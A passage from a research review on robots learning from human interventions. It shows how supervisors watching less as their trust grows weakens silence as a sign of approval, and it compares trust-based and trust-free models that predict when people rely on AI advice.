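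But people also stay silent because they are not looking. In an invented example, 80 percent of a robot's moves are good, and a supervisor who is watching stops 80 percent of the bad moves and 5 percent of the good ones. The table shows what the robot can conclude if the supervisor watches all of the moves, 72 percent or 23 percent. The last two figures come from the study by Zahedi and colleagues, in which people watched 72 percent of rounds at the lowest level of trust and 23 percent at the highest.

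| Moves watched | Chance that an unstopped move was good | Chance that a stopped move was good |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 20% |
| 72% | 90% | 20% |
| 23% | 83% | 20% |

When a very trusting supervisor stays silent, the robot's estimate rises only from 80 to 83 percent. An intervention is just as informative as before, because people can intervene only when they are watching. A robot that copies the actions nobody stopped could gradually go wrong. As it improves, people trust it more and watch it less, but it still counts their silence as being as strong a sign of approval as before.

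Effort has a similar effect. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, participants always lost points for taking control, so they could disagree with the drone and still sensibly leave it alone. MILE's constant c can represent a fixed penalty for intervening, but not one that changes when the supervisor is busy or has stopped paying attention. Korkmaz and Bıyık also mention that people may wait for the robot to fail in a way it can recover from before they step in.

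Distrust causes the opposite error. If the table-clearing arm had been learning from newcomers' interventions, RLIF's rule would have penalized it for reaching for a glass it could carry safely. A robot that modeled what the person expected could attribute the intervention to a mistaken fear, unless its designers assumed that people's expectations are accurate.

### Trust-based and trust-free predictors on new people

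No published study appears to have compared a trust-based and a trust-free predictor on the same held-out interventions with a robot. Chen and colleagues did not report such a test, Mangalindan and colleagues compared policies rather than predictions, and the ten-person test of MILE did not include a trust-based model.

*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) offers the closest comparison, though it concerns advice from a computer program. In the study, 245 people judged from short profiles whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Each person saw 20 profiles with the program's recommendation, which was right 15 times, and learned the correct answer after every decision. Li, Lu and Yin modelled acceptance of the advice with a hidden Markov model that has three levels of trust. They fitted the model to four fifths of the participants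 and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on every participant.

The hidden Markov model predicted individual decisions better than all four models without a trust variable: logistic regression, a method based on decision trees, a neural network with memory, and a formula in which people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of accepting. The first two used only the latest feedback, which may partly explain why they did worse. The neural network did not have this limitation, though 245 people are few for training one. A second trust-based model, with a fixed equation for how trust changes, predicted individual decisions significantly worse than the hidden Markov model, so including a trust variable was not enough by itself.

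*Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* (Collins, Juvina and Gluck, 2016), an older paper, supports the same conclusion. It compared a model of human learning that included a trust mechanism with five variants that had none, across 16 versions of an experiment with two games. The model with trust predicted people's behaviour better, even when they played against a computer.

Li, Lu and Yin also removed parts of their model to see which ones mattered. Predictions became significantly worse when the latest feedback could affect decisions only through trust, and not directly as well. This counts against the trust-POMDP's assumption that trust summarises everything in a person's experience that bears on the next decision. Letting the details of the current task affect decisions directly, as well as through trust, made no significant difference.
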